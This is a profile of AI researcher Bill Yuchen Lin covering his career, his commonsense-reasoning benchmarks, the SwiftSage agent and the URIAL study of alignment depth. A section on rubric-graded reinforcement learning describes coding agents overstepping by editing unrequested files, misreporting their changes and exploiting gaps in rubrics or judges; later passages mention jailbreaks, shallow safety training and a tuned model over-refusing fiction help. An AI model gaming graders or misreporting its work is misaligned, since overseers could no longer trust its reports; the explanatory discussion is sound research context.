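# Bill Yuchen Lin: career and research, from USC to AI2, the University of Washington and xAI

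## What posts has Bill Yuchen Lin held, and what does he do at xAI?

Bill Yuchen Lin (林禹臣) is a computer scientist who studies language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Lin received his PhD from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2022 and worked for nearly two years at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In November 2024 he joined xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build Grok. He is also an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington.

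Other researchers read Lin mainly for his work on what language models have learned and how to test it. As a student he worked on commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences people draw without being told (for example, that a thrown frisbee can be caught), and built the reasoning system KagNet and the CommonGen test. With SwiftSage, in 2023, he used a language model as an agent, which takes a series of actions in an environment to complete a task. Later that year he turned to alignment, the further training that takes a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and makes it follow instructions helpfully and safely. In the "Unlocking Spell" paper, he and his colleagues studied how much this training changes a model. He also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and WildBench uses a language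 model to grade other models' answers. His related work includes LLM-Blender, a system that ranks and merges the answers of several models.

### From Shanghai to Los Angeles

Most of the dates come from Lin himself. According to his 2023 CV, he studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from September 2014 to June 2018, with Kenny Zhu as his adviser. He was in the IEEE Honor Class, which he described on his student homepage in December 2017 as an elite programme modelled on MIT's teaching. He worked in Zhu's ADAPT Lab from May 2016. In the summer of 2017 he visited Wei Lu's group at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, according to his user page, *User:Yuchenlin*, on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wiki.

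Lin's undergraduate papers cover topics as varied as traffic speeds, customer reviews, communities in social networks, and slang across cultures. One of the smaller papers, written with Zhu and frequent co-author Frank Xu, looks more important in hindsight. In it, they tried to extract from text which objects people usually find near one another, a kind of fact that people rarely write down. Lin's bachelor thesis, *Common-Sense Knowledge Graph Construction and Representation*, was on the same subject and won the university's best thesis award. According to his CV, it ranked in the top 1% of the university and first in his department.

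Lin started his PhD at USC in August 2018 on an Annenberg Fellowship and finished in December 2022. His adviser, Xiang Ren, co-authored seventeen of the twenty papers that Lin selected for his 2023 CV. Of the other three, two are from his undergraduate years and one is from Google. Lin also did four research internships, the first before the PhD. Three led to papers with the manager who hosted him.

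| Internship | Dates | Manager | Subject | Paper with that manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing | October 2017 – March 2018 | Jian-Guang Lou | Answering questions from tables, in several languages | None on the CV |
| Google AI, Mountain View | May – August 2019 | Sandeep Tata | Extracting structured data from web pages and similar documents | *FreeDOM* (2020) |
| Google AI | May – August 2020 | William Cohen | Reasoning with commonsense knowledge | *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) |
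| Facebook AI Research | May – December 2021 | Scott Yih | Correcting a model continually as its inputs drift away from its training data | *On Continual Model Refinement* (2022) |

(On the student homepage the Microsoft internship starts in September 2017, a month earlier. Nothing hangs on it.)

### Seattle: AI2 and the University of Washington

Lin joined AI2's Mosaic team in February 2023. His manager was Yejin Choi, then a professor at the University of Washington, who had co-authored CommonGen with him in 2020. Lin's *Invited Talks* list also includes a talk at AI2 in September 2022, hosted by Choi.

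Lin's title at AI2 varies between sources. He is a "Young Investigator", AI2's name for a postdoctoral post, on his CV and in *Bill Yuchen Lin*, a speaker biography on the conference-talk site Underline. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, he has listed both "postdoc" and "research scientist" on one line, while the University of Washington lists only "research scientist". He probably joined as a postdoc and later moved up to research scientist, but no source gives the date of the change.

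Lin published many papers while at AI2. His page on dblp, the standard index of computer science papers, is titled *Bill Y. Lin* and lists 27 preprints for 2024 alone. He is first author of only one, WildBench. He is listed last on five others, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the project, and in the middle on the rest. A paper "by Lin" from this period is therefore often the work of a student he advised or a large team he belonged to. This pattern began at USC. Dongfu Jiang, the first author of LLM-Blender, was an undergraduate at Zhejiang University when they worked together, and is one of nine student co-authors and interns whom Lin credits by name on his site.

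Sources describe Lin's University of Washington post differently. The most authoritative is his staff page in the university's department of electrical and computer engineering, *Bill Yuchen Lin*, which lists him as an affiliate assistant professor. Universities generally give affiliate appointments to people whose main job is elsewhere. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, called him a "visiting" assistant professor, which is probably a loose translation. More misleadingly, the *Bill Yuchen Lin* entry in LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers, lists him as an "incoming" assistant professor, which suggests that he is about to leave industry for a faculty job. That entry is unreliable because it links to a Google Scholar account with a different identifier from the one on Lin's own CV. Its compilers may well have confused him with somebody else.

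Lin works on language, but his post was in electrical engineering. Radha Poovendran, a professor in that department who works on security, may be part of the reason. The dblp list for 2024 and 2025 has seven papers by Lin and Poovendran together, several of them on attacks against aligned models.

The university's page still lists AI2 as his employer. It was written around the time he moved to xAI in November 2024, since it mentions a prize from a robotics conference held that month.

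### The work at xAI

At xAI, Lin has worked on post-training, the training a model receives after the base model is built, including training on example answers and reinforcement learning. He worked on Grok 3, which xAI released three months after he arrived, and the smaller Grok 3 Mini, and then on reinforcement learning for coding agents. In 2025, 鉅亨網 named him among the core Chinese members of the Grok 4 team but did not describe his role.

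The fullest public account is 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means roughly "Chinese AI engineers also caught SpaceX's rocket to riches". Its subject is stock, and the careers in it draw on public résumés, so it is only about as good as what engineers write about themselves. It places Lin with Jie Huang, Zhuoran Shen and Yingru Li in a group that works on reasoning, post-training and code. (A Jie Huang is also a co-author of two of Lin's 2024 papers, though the name is a common one.)

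Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, was already a priority at xAI. Palazzolo writes in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company reported using ten times as much computing power on it for Grok 4 as for the previous generation. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, the method has worked best where rewards are verifiable, as in mathematics and programming. For example, a program can run code to check whether it works.

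Even in programming, this has limits. A coding agent can pass every test and still rewrite files that nobody asked it to touch, or misreport what it changed. One way to train agents to avoid such faults is to grade their work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One common version of the method works as follows.

1. A person or another model writes a rubric for the task and gives each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$.
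2. The model attempts the task several times. For a coding agent an attempt is a whole run: the files it opens, the edits it makes, the commands it tries, its closing message.
3. A judge model reads each attempt and marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$). Where a program can do the checking, it does.
4. The marks combine into one reward between 0 and 1, $r = \sum_k w_k s_k / \sum_k w_k$.
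5. Each attempt's reward is set against the average of the group, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for the others, and the cycle starts again with new tasks.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The rubric gives 5 points if the tests pass, 2 if the agent leaves unrelated files alone, 2 if it adds a test for the bug and 1 if its explanation is accurate. Four attempts earn 10, 6, 4 and 2 points, so the rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.55. Training pushes the model strongly towards the first attempt ($+0.45$) and away from the last ($-0.35$). The second attempt has almost no effect ($+0.05$) because, although it fixed the bug and explained the fix accurately, it changed unrelated files and added no test. It would have tied for first if the rubric had only counted the tests. If all four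 attempts had earned the same score, every $A_i$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. A useful rubric therefore has to give different scores to the attempts the model actually makes.

The judge is the weak point, because training rewards whatever it accepts, and it may accept a confident, well-written explanation of a broken fix. The rubric can also have gaps, and if an agent earns points through one, training will make it do so more often. This kind of training therefore needs good graders and good tests, and Lin had been building similar things at AI2.

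That may be why xAI wanted him, but this is a guess. The company has published little about his role, and nothing that shows which graders he uses or how his work affected any Grok model. The closest thing to a job description is xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a post on the Grok Code team that combines coding agents, reinforcement learning and evaluation, though it describes a type of job at xAI rather than Lin's own.

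Musk admitted at a conference that xAI was "currently behind on coding", Woo and Wayt report in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*. xAI and Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, later built a model together. They planned to launch it in July to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. No source connects Lin with that model by name.

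### From xAI to SpaceXSI

The "SpaceXAI" in that title is the same employer after a merger. The headlines in *xAI*, a running file on the company by the Chinese news site DoNews, give the sequence. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its merger with xAI on 3 February 2026. By 30 March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI. News came on 7 May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and take the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. On 4 October, Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

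The 字母榜 article of 14 June 2026 names Lin among the engineers who remained after the founders left, and it is the latest evidence that he works at xAI. Many people left the company in the first half of the year, so his position may have changed since.

### Honours and service

Neither Lin's CV nor the university's page names the papers that won his paper awards. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, with Seonghyeon Ye as first author, almost certainly won the best paper award at the language and robotics workshop of the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning. It is the only paper on robot learning that dblp lists for Lin that year. Lin also won the runner-up prize for best paper at The Web Conference 2020 and the best paper award at TrustNLP 2021, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. His list of selected publications has no entry for either venue, and no source identifies the winning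 papers. In 2021, Baidu included him in its list of "AI rising stars" among Chinese students.

In 2023 he was an area chair for ACL's annual conference, helping to oversee the review of submissions. The University of Washington now lists him as a senior area chair for ACL and an area chair for the International Conference on Learning Representations. He helped organise workshops on commonsense reasoning and on federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate machines. He and five colleagues wrote a short book, *Knowledge-augmented Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2024), on a subject he had taught in conference tutorials since 2022.

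### Online presence and public statements

Lin publishes as "Bill Yuchen Lin" to stay consistent with his older papers, but he writes on his site that he would be happy to be called Yuchen, and that "BiLL" stands for "Beauty in Language Learning". He was also an editor of *Linguistic Lunch*, a Chinese blog on linguistics that had 180,000 subscribers before its editors suspended it.

Lin uses his online accounts mostly for work. He releases code on GitHub, where he has pinned LLM-Blender, WildBench and ZeroEval, a framework for running evaluations, to the top of his profile. He also wrote Rebiber, a small program that replaces preprint entries in a bibliography with the details of the published versions. He has announced papers and benchmarks on X as @billyuchenlin. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows that he belongs to the groups behind many of his projects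 and to xAI's own group. The newest of the 25 papers linked there is *CrossWordBench*, a crossword benchmark from spring 2025, about five months after he joined xAI. William Cohen, his former host at Google, is a co-author.

No public statement by Lin on the risks of advanced AI, safety policy or AI regulation has turned up, including on his own pages and the university's. He has worked on safety as a technical problem. With Poovendran and others he wrote *SafeDecoding* (2024), on defending models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an aligned model into answering harmful requests. He also wrote *WildGuard* (2024) with seven others, a moderation tool that detects such prompts and harmful answers. These papers don't establish his views on catastrophic risk or regulation, since many people work on jailbreaks without holding any particular view on either.

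## What did his research find about common sense in language models?

People learn common sense, such as the fact that spilled water makes a floor slippery, from everyday life, according to *Does AI understand common sense?* (2024), an article from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering. Language models learn mostly from text, which is a poor source of such facts because writers leave out what their readers already know.

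The models of 2018–2022 were also limited by how they were trained. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its stronger variant RoBERTa learned by filling in words removed from sentences. This teaches a model which words tend to occur together, but words that often occur together can still make a false or silly sentence.

Lin spent much of his PhD on common sense in language models. In the slides for his qualifying examination, *Improving Language Models with Common-Sense Knowledge for Reasoning*, Lin (2021) sorted his projects into methods, such as KagNet, and new benchmarks, such as CommonGen and NumerSense. The scores below all come from models that are now several generations old.

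### KagNet: looking facts up in a graph

CommonsenseQA is a set of 12,102 multiple-choice questions from 2019. It was hard because the wrong options are closely related to the question. One question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the options include a classroom, a desk drawer and an office. Glue sticks turn up in all three, so a model that only knows which words go together has little to choose by. (The answer is the office, because of the word "adults".)

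Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, tried to supply the missing knowledge from ConceptNet, a large public knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a network of facts, each linking two concepts by a relation, such as "frisbee, used for, catching". KagNet pairs the question with each candidate answer and scores each pair.

1. It matches words in the question and the answer to concepts in ConceptNet, ignoring endings and very common words.
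2. It searches the graph for paths of up to three facts from each question concept to each answer concept. A path might run from "adult" through "work" to "office".
3. It discards doubtful paths. A separate model rates how believable each fact is, and a path's rating is the product of the ratings of its facts. About two thirds of the paths survive.
4. It gives every concept a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adjusts the vector to the concept's neighbours in the graph. This helps with a word like "close", which means one thing beside "door" and another beside "distance". If $h_i$ is the vector of concept $i$ and $N_i$ the set of its neighbours, the update is $h_i' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{self}} h_i + \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} W h_j\big)$, where training sets the matrices $W_{\text{self}}$ and $W$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function.
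5. An LSTM, a network that reads sequences, goes through each path fact by fact and turns it into a single vector.
6. KagNet takes a weighted average of the paths between each pair of concepts, and then a weighted sum over the pairs. The weights depend partly on BERT's own reading of the question and answer, so a path through an irrelevant sense of a word should count for little.
7. A small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest score is KagNet's answer.

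KagNet answered 58.9% of the official test questions correctly, while people answered 88.9%. BERT-Large, which had trained on the same questions as KagNet but without the graph, scored 56.7%. KagNet's score was the best on the public leaderboard in May 2019, but its gain over BERT-Large amounts to only about 25 more correct answers on a test of 1,140 questions. KagNet also beat BERT by more than two points on two other tests of everyday reasoning, without further training.

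The graph also shows which paths received the most weight. That is more than BERT offers, though a heavy weight doesn't prove that a path decided the answer. Some failures are also easy to trace. KagNet sometimes chose the opposite of the right answer because its matching step ignores negation.

A better language model helped much more than the graph did. On the development set, the questions researchers use for tuning, BERT-Large scored 62.34%, and adding KagNet raised this to 64.46%. RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text, scored 77.47% by itself, and adding KagNet raised this by only 0.09 points, to 77.56%. Lin and colleagues attributed the limit to biases in the dataset and the lack of any way to compare plausible answers with each other. It seems at least as likely that RoBERTa had already learned most of the useful facts in ConceptNet from its training text.

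### CommonGen: writing a plausible sentence

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference the next year, asks models to produce a sensible answer, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires them to recognise one. The model receives a few everyday concepts in no particular order and has to write a sentence that uses all of them to describe an ordinary scene.

Given the words *dog, frisbee, catch, throw*, a good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The writer has to know that dogs catch frisbees but don't throw them, and so must add a person who isn't on the list. Models of the time wrote grammatical sentences in which a dog throws a frisbee, which is impossible.

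The dataset has 35,141 sets of concepts and about 79,000 sentences. The training sentences are captions of photographs and videos. For the development and test data, crowd workers wrote new sentences, partly because models might already have seen the captions. The split is deliberately hard, with no two concepts from the same set in the test data appearing together in training. One set in the test data is *pear, basket, pick, put, tree*, and "pear" appears nowhere in the training data, so a model has to work by analogy with, say, apples.

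The main measure, SPICE, compares the objects and relations in a model's sentence with those in sentences that people wrote. The best model, Google's T5-Large, scored 28.86 after training on the task, against 52.43 for people. People score well below 100 because two people given the same words often describe different scenes. T5 included 95% of the words it was given, and people included 99%, so most of the gap comes from how T5 put the words together.

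SPICE gives higher scores to sentences that resemble the human ones, so a sensible but unusual sentence can lose points. To check the scores, Lin's team had five graduate students compare the models' sentences for plausibility. The students' ranking agreed closely with the SPICE ranking (a correlation of 0.94), although there were only six models to rank.

CommonGen suggested another way to supply knowledge. Lin and colleagues used models trained on it to write a sentence connecting each CommonsenseQA question with each answer option, then gave RoBERTa that sentence along with the question. Sentences from the best model raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.4%, a modest gain, though KagNet's graph had given it almost none. Sentences from the weakest models lowered accuracy.

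Other researchers have since used the dataset to test models without training them on it. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) used its 1,497 test sets to check whether large models could include the required words from instructions alone.

### NumerSense: how many legs has a bird?

NumerSense tests a narrower kind of knowledge in a simpler way. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) took sentences such as "a bird usually has two legs", blanked out the number, and had the model rank twelve number words (including "no") by how well each fit. The model scored a point if it ranked the correct word first. For the bird sentence, BERT-Large ranked "four" first.

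| | Original sentences | With altered sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large after extra training | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| People, from memory | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| People, with Wikipedia | 96.3% | 93.7% |

The extra training used 10,492 other sentences containing numbers. It helped, but it is unclear whether RoBERTa learned new facts from those sentences or learned to retrieve facts it already had.

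Each altered sentence adds one adjective that shouldn't change the answer. BERT correctly gave "four" for a sentence about wheels, but switched to "two" when "wheels" became "round wheels". The right-hand column understates the drop in accuracy because it mixes altered and original sentences. The test has 1,131 originals and 2,014 altered versions, so the best model must have got only about 44% of the altered ones right. The added adjectives hardly affected people's answers.

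In a further experiment, the team replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words in the pattern "a … usually has … legs". BERT-Large still gave "four" an average probability of 39%, about twice that of "two". This suggests that its wrong answers came from associating "four" with "legs", largely regardless of the subject of the sentence. RoBERTa showed the same bias, but less strongly.

A test that counts only right answers can overstate what a model has learned. A model that outputs "four" whenever "legs" appears in the prompt will be right about dogs, cats, horses and tables, even if it has learned nothing about any of them.

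### Answering without options

In *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) removed the answer options from three existing tests, because people who ask a search engine or a chatbot a question don't supply five possible answers. They then built DrFact, which answers questions by searching about a million sentences of general knowledge. Asked what can help alleviate global warming, it might start from a sentence about carbon dioxide contributing to warming, move to one about trees removing carbon dioxide, and offer "tree". Each new sentence has to share a concept with the last one and also fit the question. By the lenient standard of having a correct answer anywhere in its top 50 guesses, DrFact succeeded on 70.9% of questions, against 66.8% for a leading text-search method. *CoSe-Co* (2022) later reported that a plain T5-Base model trained on the task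 did better than DrFact, and that adding paths from a knowledge graph improved T5 by a few more points.

### SwiftSage: common sense in action

In his 2021 slides, Lin listed acting in a physical environment as a future direction. By 2023 he was working on this at AI2, where he wrote the SwiftSage paper with Xiang Ren, Yejin Choi and others. This time the common sense came from GPT-4 instead of a knowledge graph.

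The setting was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent does school science experiments. It has 30 types of task, ten locations and about 200 types of object. To find out whether a substance conducts electricity, for example, the agent must find the right room, collect a battery and a light bulb, build a circuit and read the result. Things also go wrong at random. If the stove is broken, the agent has to find another source of heat.

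*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two models, an idea taken from the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

Swift is the fast part, a T5 model with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It was trained to imitate a program that could already solve the training tasks. Its input is the last ten actions and their results, the current room and what the agent is carrying, and its output is the next action. It takes little compute and starts tasks well. But its training data contained only flawless runs, so it never learned to recover from a mistake and may keep trying to light a broken stove.

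Sage, the slow part, calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 identifies the objects the task needs and those still missing, lists the subgoals, picks the next one, and checks whether the agent has made a mistake that needs fixing. In the second, it turns the next subgoal into a list of typically about five commands that the simulator accepts.

Swift is in charge at the start. Control passes to Sage if any of these things happens:

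- five steps in a row earn no points;
- Swift proposes an action that is impossible in the current situation;
- the next action is critical, such as giving the final answer of an experiment;
- the result of an action shows that something unexpected has happened, such as the broken stove.

Once the agent has worked through Sage's list, Swift takes over again.

The team compared SwiftSage with three other ways of using GPT-4 as an agent. SayCan has the model suggest actions and ranks them by feasibility. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning between actions. Reflexion adds further attempts, in which the model reviews its earlier mistakes.

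| Agent | Average score (out of 100) | Score on the longest tasks | GPT-4 tokens per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 33.8 | 23.7 | 1,856 |
| ReAct | 36.4 | 21.1 | 1,971 |
| Reflexion | 45.3 | 30.2 | 2,983 |
| SwiftSage | 84.7 | 83.0 | 757 |

SwiftSage outscored the other three methods by a very large margin. It was also the cheapest to run, because it called GPT-4 only when needed and got several actions from each plan. Reflexion scored lower even though it had up to four attempts at each task.

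Some of the margin comes from training data, however. Swift alone, without GPT-4, scored 49.2, higher than all three rivals. It had been trained on many solved examples of the same 30 types of task (with different objects and rooms), while the rivals were given only one or two examples of each. The rise from 49.2 to 84.7 is still impressive, and it is a fairer measure of what the division of labour achieved.

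It is less clear how well the design would work elsewhere. ScienceWorld awards points for intermediate steps, and SwiftSage uses them to detect when it is stuck. Most real tasks have no running score. The switching rules are hand-written, and Lin and colleagues suggested that a later system should learn when to switch. They also noted that nothing in SwiftSage stops it from taking a dangerous action, such as picking something out of a blast furnace.

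### What became of the problem

Current chatbots can correctly answer how many legs a bird has and easily write the frisbee sentence, so the scores from 2019–2023 don't show how well they perform. By 2024, leaderboard results already suggested near-human common sense, and researchers were turning to how well those results hold up on unfamiliar questions. Shen's *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* addresses this subject. The "round wheels" example in NumerSense had given reason for a similar concern four years earlier.

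Researchers were still working on common sense in language models in 2026. Wang's doctoral thesis from Hong Kong, *From Conceptualization to Metaphysical Reasoning* (2026), presents concept-based methods and tests meant to make language models' reasoning more robust and help it generalize to new cases. CommonGen had tested one kind of generalization by keeping every pair of test concepts out of the training data.

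## How much did he find that alignment training changes a model?

In December 2023 Lin and seven colleagues at AI2 and the University of Washington published a study concluding that alignment training mostly teaches a model a style, and that the model already had the knowledge in its answers. Before alignment, a base model has learned a great deal from its training text but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question by repeating it, inventing more questions or rambling. Developers usually correct this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer.

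### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A few months earlier, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

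A thousand examples can't contain much of the knowledge an assistant needs, so most of it presumably came from pretraining. But this evidence is indirect, because it shows how little training was enough without showing what that training changed.

### Comparing two models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, the conference version of the December paper, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) looked for the change directly by comparing each base model with an aligned model built from it.

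1. The aligned model answers a question, always writing the token it considers most probable.
2. At each position $t$, the base model receives the question and the first $t-1$ tokens of the aligned model's answer.
3. The base model gives every possible next token a probability. Sorted by probability, the token that the aligned model actually wrote has some rank $\eta_t$.
4. The position is *unshifted* if $\eta_t = 1$, *marginal* if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if $\eta_t > 3$.

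To illustrate with invented ranks, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the aligned model writes "Thank you for asking! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The base model might rank "Thank" 40th, since few texts begin an answer that way, and "asking" second, behind "your". It might rank every other token first, including "Canberra". Counting punctuation, ten tokens are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. In this example, training has added a polite opening to an answer the base model could already give.

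The real figures, from 1,000 questions, are similar.

| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Llama-2-7b-chat shifted most, and it is the only one of the three that also had reinforcement learning. The tokens that shifted most often concerned style and safety: "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot", "sorry", and the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. When the team asked for the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were mostly unshifted. The marker that ends an answer comes first in the list of shifted tokens for all three pairs. Some of that may be an artefact, because the two models in a pair received the question in different formats.

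The base and aligned models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth, on average, among the base model's predictions. By the end of long answers, the base model gave that choice a probability close to 1.

The test favors the base model, however, because the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's answer so far, even after points where it would have chosen differently. Llama-2-7b's first choice differed from the chat model's at 22.3% of positions, or about 45 times in a 200-token answer, so on its own it would soon have been writing a different answer. The percentages therefore show that a base model can follow a good answer closely, but not that it could produce one.

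### URIAL: aligning a model with a prompt

Lin's team built URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment") to test whether a base model could act as an assistant without further training. It uses in-context learning, which steers a model through its input and leaves its weights unchanged. URIAL puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. The questions ask about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to take cruel revenge, which the answer politely declines to explain. The two longer answers open warmly, set out numbered points and end with a short summary, and the base model continues this pattern when it answers a new question.

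The team tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions from existing collections. GPT-4 served as the judge model for 800 ordinary ones and graded helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded safety on the other 200, which tried to draw out harmful answers. These are the averages over all six aspects:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
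| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the official tuned versions of the two stronger base models. GPT-4 scored about 4.8. The style of the example answers mattered a good deal. Three examples with plain answers had raised Llama-2-7b only to 3.18, though URIAL's prompt also added the description of the assistant.

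Human annotators were less decisive than the judge models. On a sample of 100 questions, they preferred URIAL to the tuned Mistral 20.0% of the time, preferred the tuned model 8.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. The result for Llama-2-70b was similar. It is therefore fairer to describe URIAL as about as good as the tuned models than as better.

The team also found cases where tuning had done damage. The tuned Mistral answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly, and the tuned Llama-2-70b refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The team chose these examples, so they show that tuning can do harm, but not how often it does. Lin and colleagues didn't recommend URIAL for everything, writing that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

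### When one token changes the whole answer

"Superficial" can mean that alignment adds little knowledge, or that it makes little difference to what a model does. The token test supports only the claim about knowledge. If someone asks a model for help with a crime, an answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably be a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" will probably give the help. That first token is only 0.5% of a 200-token answer, but changing it can determine whether the model responds safely.

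*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers, enough to start a refusal. Starting an unaligned model's answers with a refusal made the model about as safe as an aligned one. But the protection fails if an answer gets past the first few tokens without refusing. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) suggests this happens because people put refusals at the start, so the training examples do too, and because training discourages a model from straying far from its original behaviour.

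Models refuse some harmful requests even before alignment training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. This fits the hypothesis, since training strengthened an existing behaviour. But the share of harmful requests that got through fell from about half to a tenth, which is too large a change to call superficial in a public chatbot.

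Recent base models may have been trained on the output of aligned ones, which further complicates the question. Posting on Hugging Face as yuchenlin, Lin introduced BaseChat, a demo that lets people chat with base models through URIAL. He had noticed that responses from the base version of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, often named OpenAI as its developer. Its training text presumably included many ChatGPT answers. If so, some of the behavior that URIAL "unlocks" comes from another company's earlier alignment training.

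Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team later tested directly whether a few tokens can matter this much. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method and at more than 98% with another. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, while inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions reduced its accuracy to the base level. The trained model was also mostly choosing among tokens to which the base model already assigned high probability, so this result supports both sides of the argument.

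### How URIAL did on other tests

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores the answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL: first answer | URIAL: follow-up | Tuned: first answer | Tuned: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
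| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions on first answers only for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin's team had tested. It clearly lost with the stronger base models, which counts against the team's conclusion that tuning matters less when the base model is good. URIAL probably won with Mistral and Llama 2 because their early tuned versions were weak.

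The follow-up scores are even worse, partly because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

They also found that the settings for choosing tokens matter a great deal. With URIAL's settings but without its prompt, a newer Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. The settings can't explain the large gains over a plain prompt in Lin's own results, because both prompts used the same settings. But the 6.61 score suggests that base models follow instructions better than their reputation implies, which supports the hypothesis.

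For Mistral's first answers, putting up to 50 examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on the same examples. With more examples, fine-tuning kept improving the answers while prompting levelled off. Fine-tuning was also clearly better on follow-up questions, even though neither method's examples included any, so it had taught the model something more general than the prompt did.

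### What reinforcement learning adds

The superficial alignment hypothesis fits chat style better than it fits reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned several Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and scored them on tasks with objective answers. Style soon stopped improving, after as few as 100 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), but reasoning kept improving with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that suitable training made models much better at using new knowledge, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

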